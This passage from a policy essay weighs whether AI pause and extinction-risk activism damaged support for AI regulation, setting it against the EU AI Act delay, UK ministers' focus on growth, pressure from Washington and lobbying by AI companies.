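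This is a good objection to ranking policies by such sums, but it doesn't refute the worry about extinction, which doesn't depend on future generations. About eight billion people are alive today, so a policy that cut the risk by one in 10,000 would save 800,000 of them on average. That estimate is just as uncertain, but governments also use uncertain estimates to plan for pandemics and nuclear accidents.

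Loi and colleagues' third argument is that extinction seems a neutral concern because everyone opposes it. They think this lets companies look responsible without giving up profit, since rules about a hypothetical future system cost them nothing today. That was more plausible before legislators began writing duties for the most powerful current models, and it poorly describes a demand to stop training larger ones.

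AlgorithmWatch cites Politico's reporting, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy's money and a fellow in Senator Heinrich's office as evidence of influence. It thinks these groups have too much credibility with officials, the opposite of the harm that Levin and Leicht fear. It doesn't mention protests. It does identify another possible problem, which is division among people who want to regulate AI companies. Rights groups are their natural allies, but some now regard the extinction argument as a rival, and a divided coalition can lose a vote even if legislators respect every part of it.

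### The delay

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of these duties were due to apply that August and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. A year before the postponement, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act.

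The choice of what to delay counts somewhat against the claim that pause activism damaged credibility. Legislators postponed the rules on hiring, credit, education and similar uses, where rights groups had campaigned hardest. The duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to extinction worries, had begun to apply in August 2025. If legislators had been reacting against warnings of extinction, they would more likely have postponed those duties instead. Kyle made a similar choice when he dropped bias from his institute's work and kept loss of control.

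### Rival explanations

British ministers most often give competitiveness as their reason, and it was shaping their policy by 2022. Kyle introduced the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 as a way to grow the economy. In a Lords debate on an AI bill, recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer said that "the UK fears impeding growth and points to Europe". The same concern arose in Brussels. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies, and von der Leyen made simpler rules a priority.

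Pressure from Washington fits the timing better. Labour still planned a frontier AI bill in the summer of 2024, and Trump won that November. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with his administration. Trump also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, which gave Brussels a reason to hesitate. But the European companies that asked for a delay did so for their own benefit, so pressure from Washington can't be the whole explanation.

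AI companies and their allies also lobbied the British government, meeting ministers hundreds of times in little over a year. The government depended on some of these companies for access to their models, and Leong told the Lords that it had signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere to secure it. A government that needs a company's cooperation to test or use a model will be slower to impose requirements on that company.

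Changes of government explain less than one might expect. Britain has had three prime ministers since the white paper, and none has introduced a frontier AI bill. A House of Commons committee heard that summer of a Financial Times report that Andy Burnham's team worried about "unfettered tech boosterism" on the American model. Burnham then gave the AI minister a seat at Cabinet, but his government's September update still had no such bill. In Brussels, the same Commission president quoted the extinction statement in 2023 and proposed the delay in 2025, but the European Parliament had moved to the right in between, which made the delay easier to pass.

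Labour promised an AI bill in 2024, but had cooled on it by early 2025 and has not introduced one. Pause activism was still small and changed too little in those months to explain the shift. Trump's victory and the government's search for growth both fit the timing, and ministers have talked openly about growth.

Activism could matter more now that thousands of people are joining PauseAI UK and Sobel's bill for a ban is before the Commons. Its effect may show in what ministers do with the narrower security measures they say they are exploring. If they drop the measures and privately say that supporting them would look like siding with Sobel, the activists will have done damage. Sobel's bill may have helped if ministers instead adopt the measures and present them as the sensible alternative to a ban.
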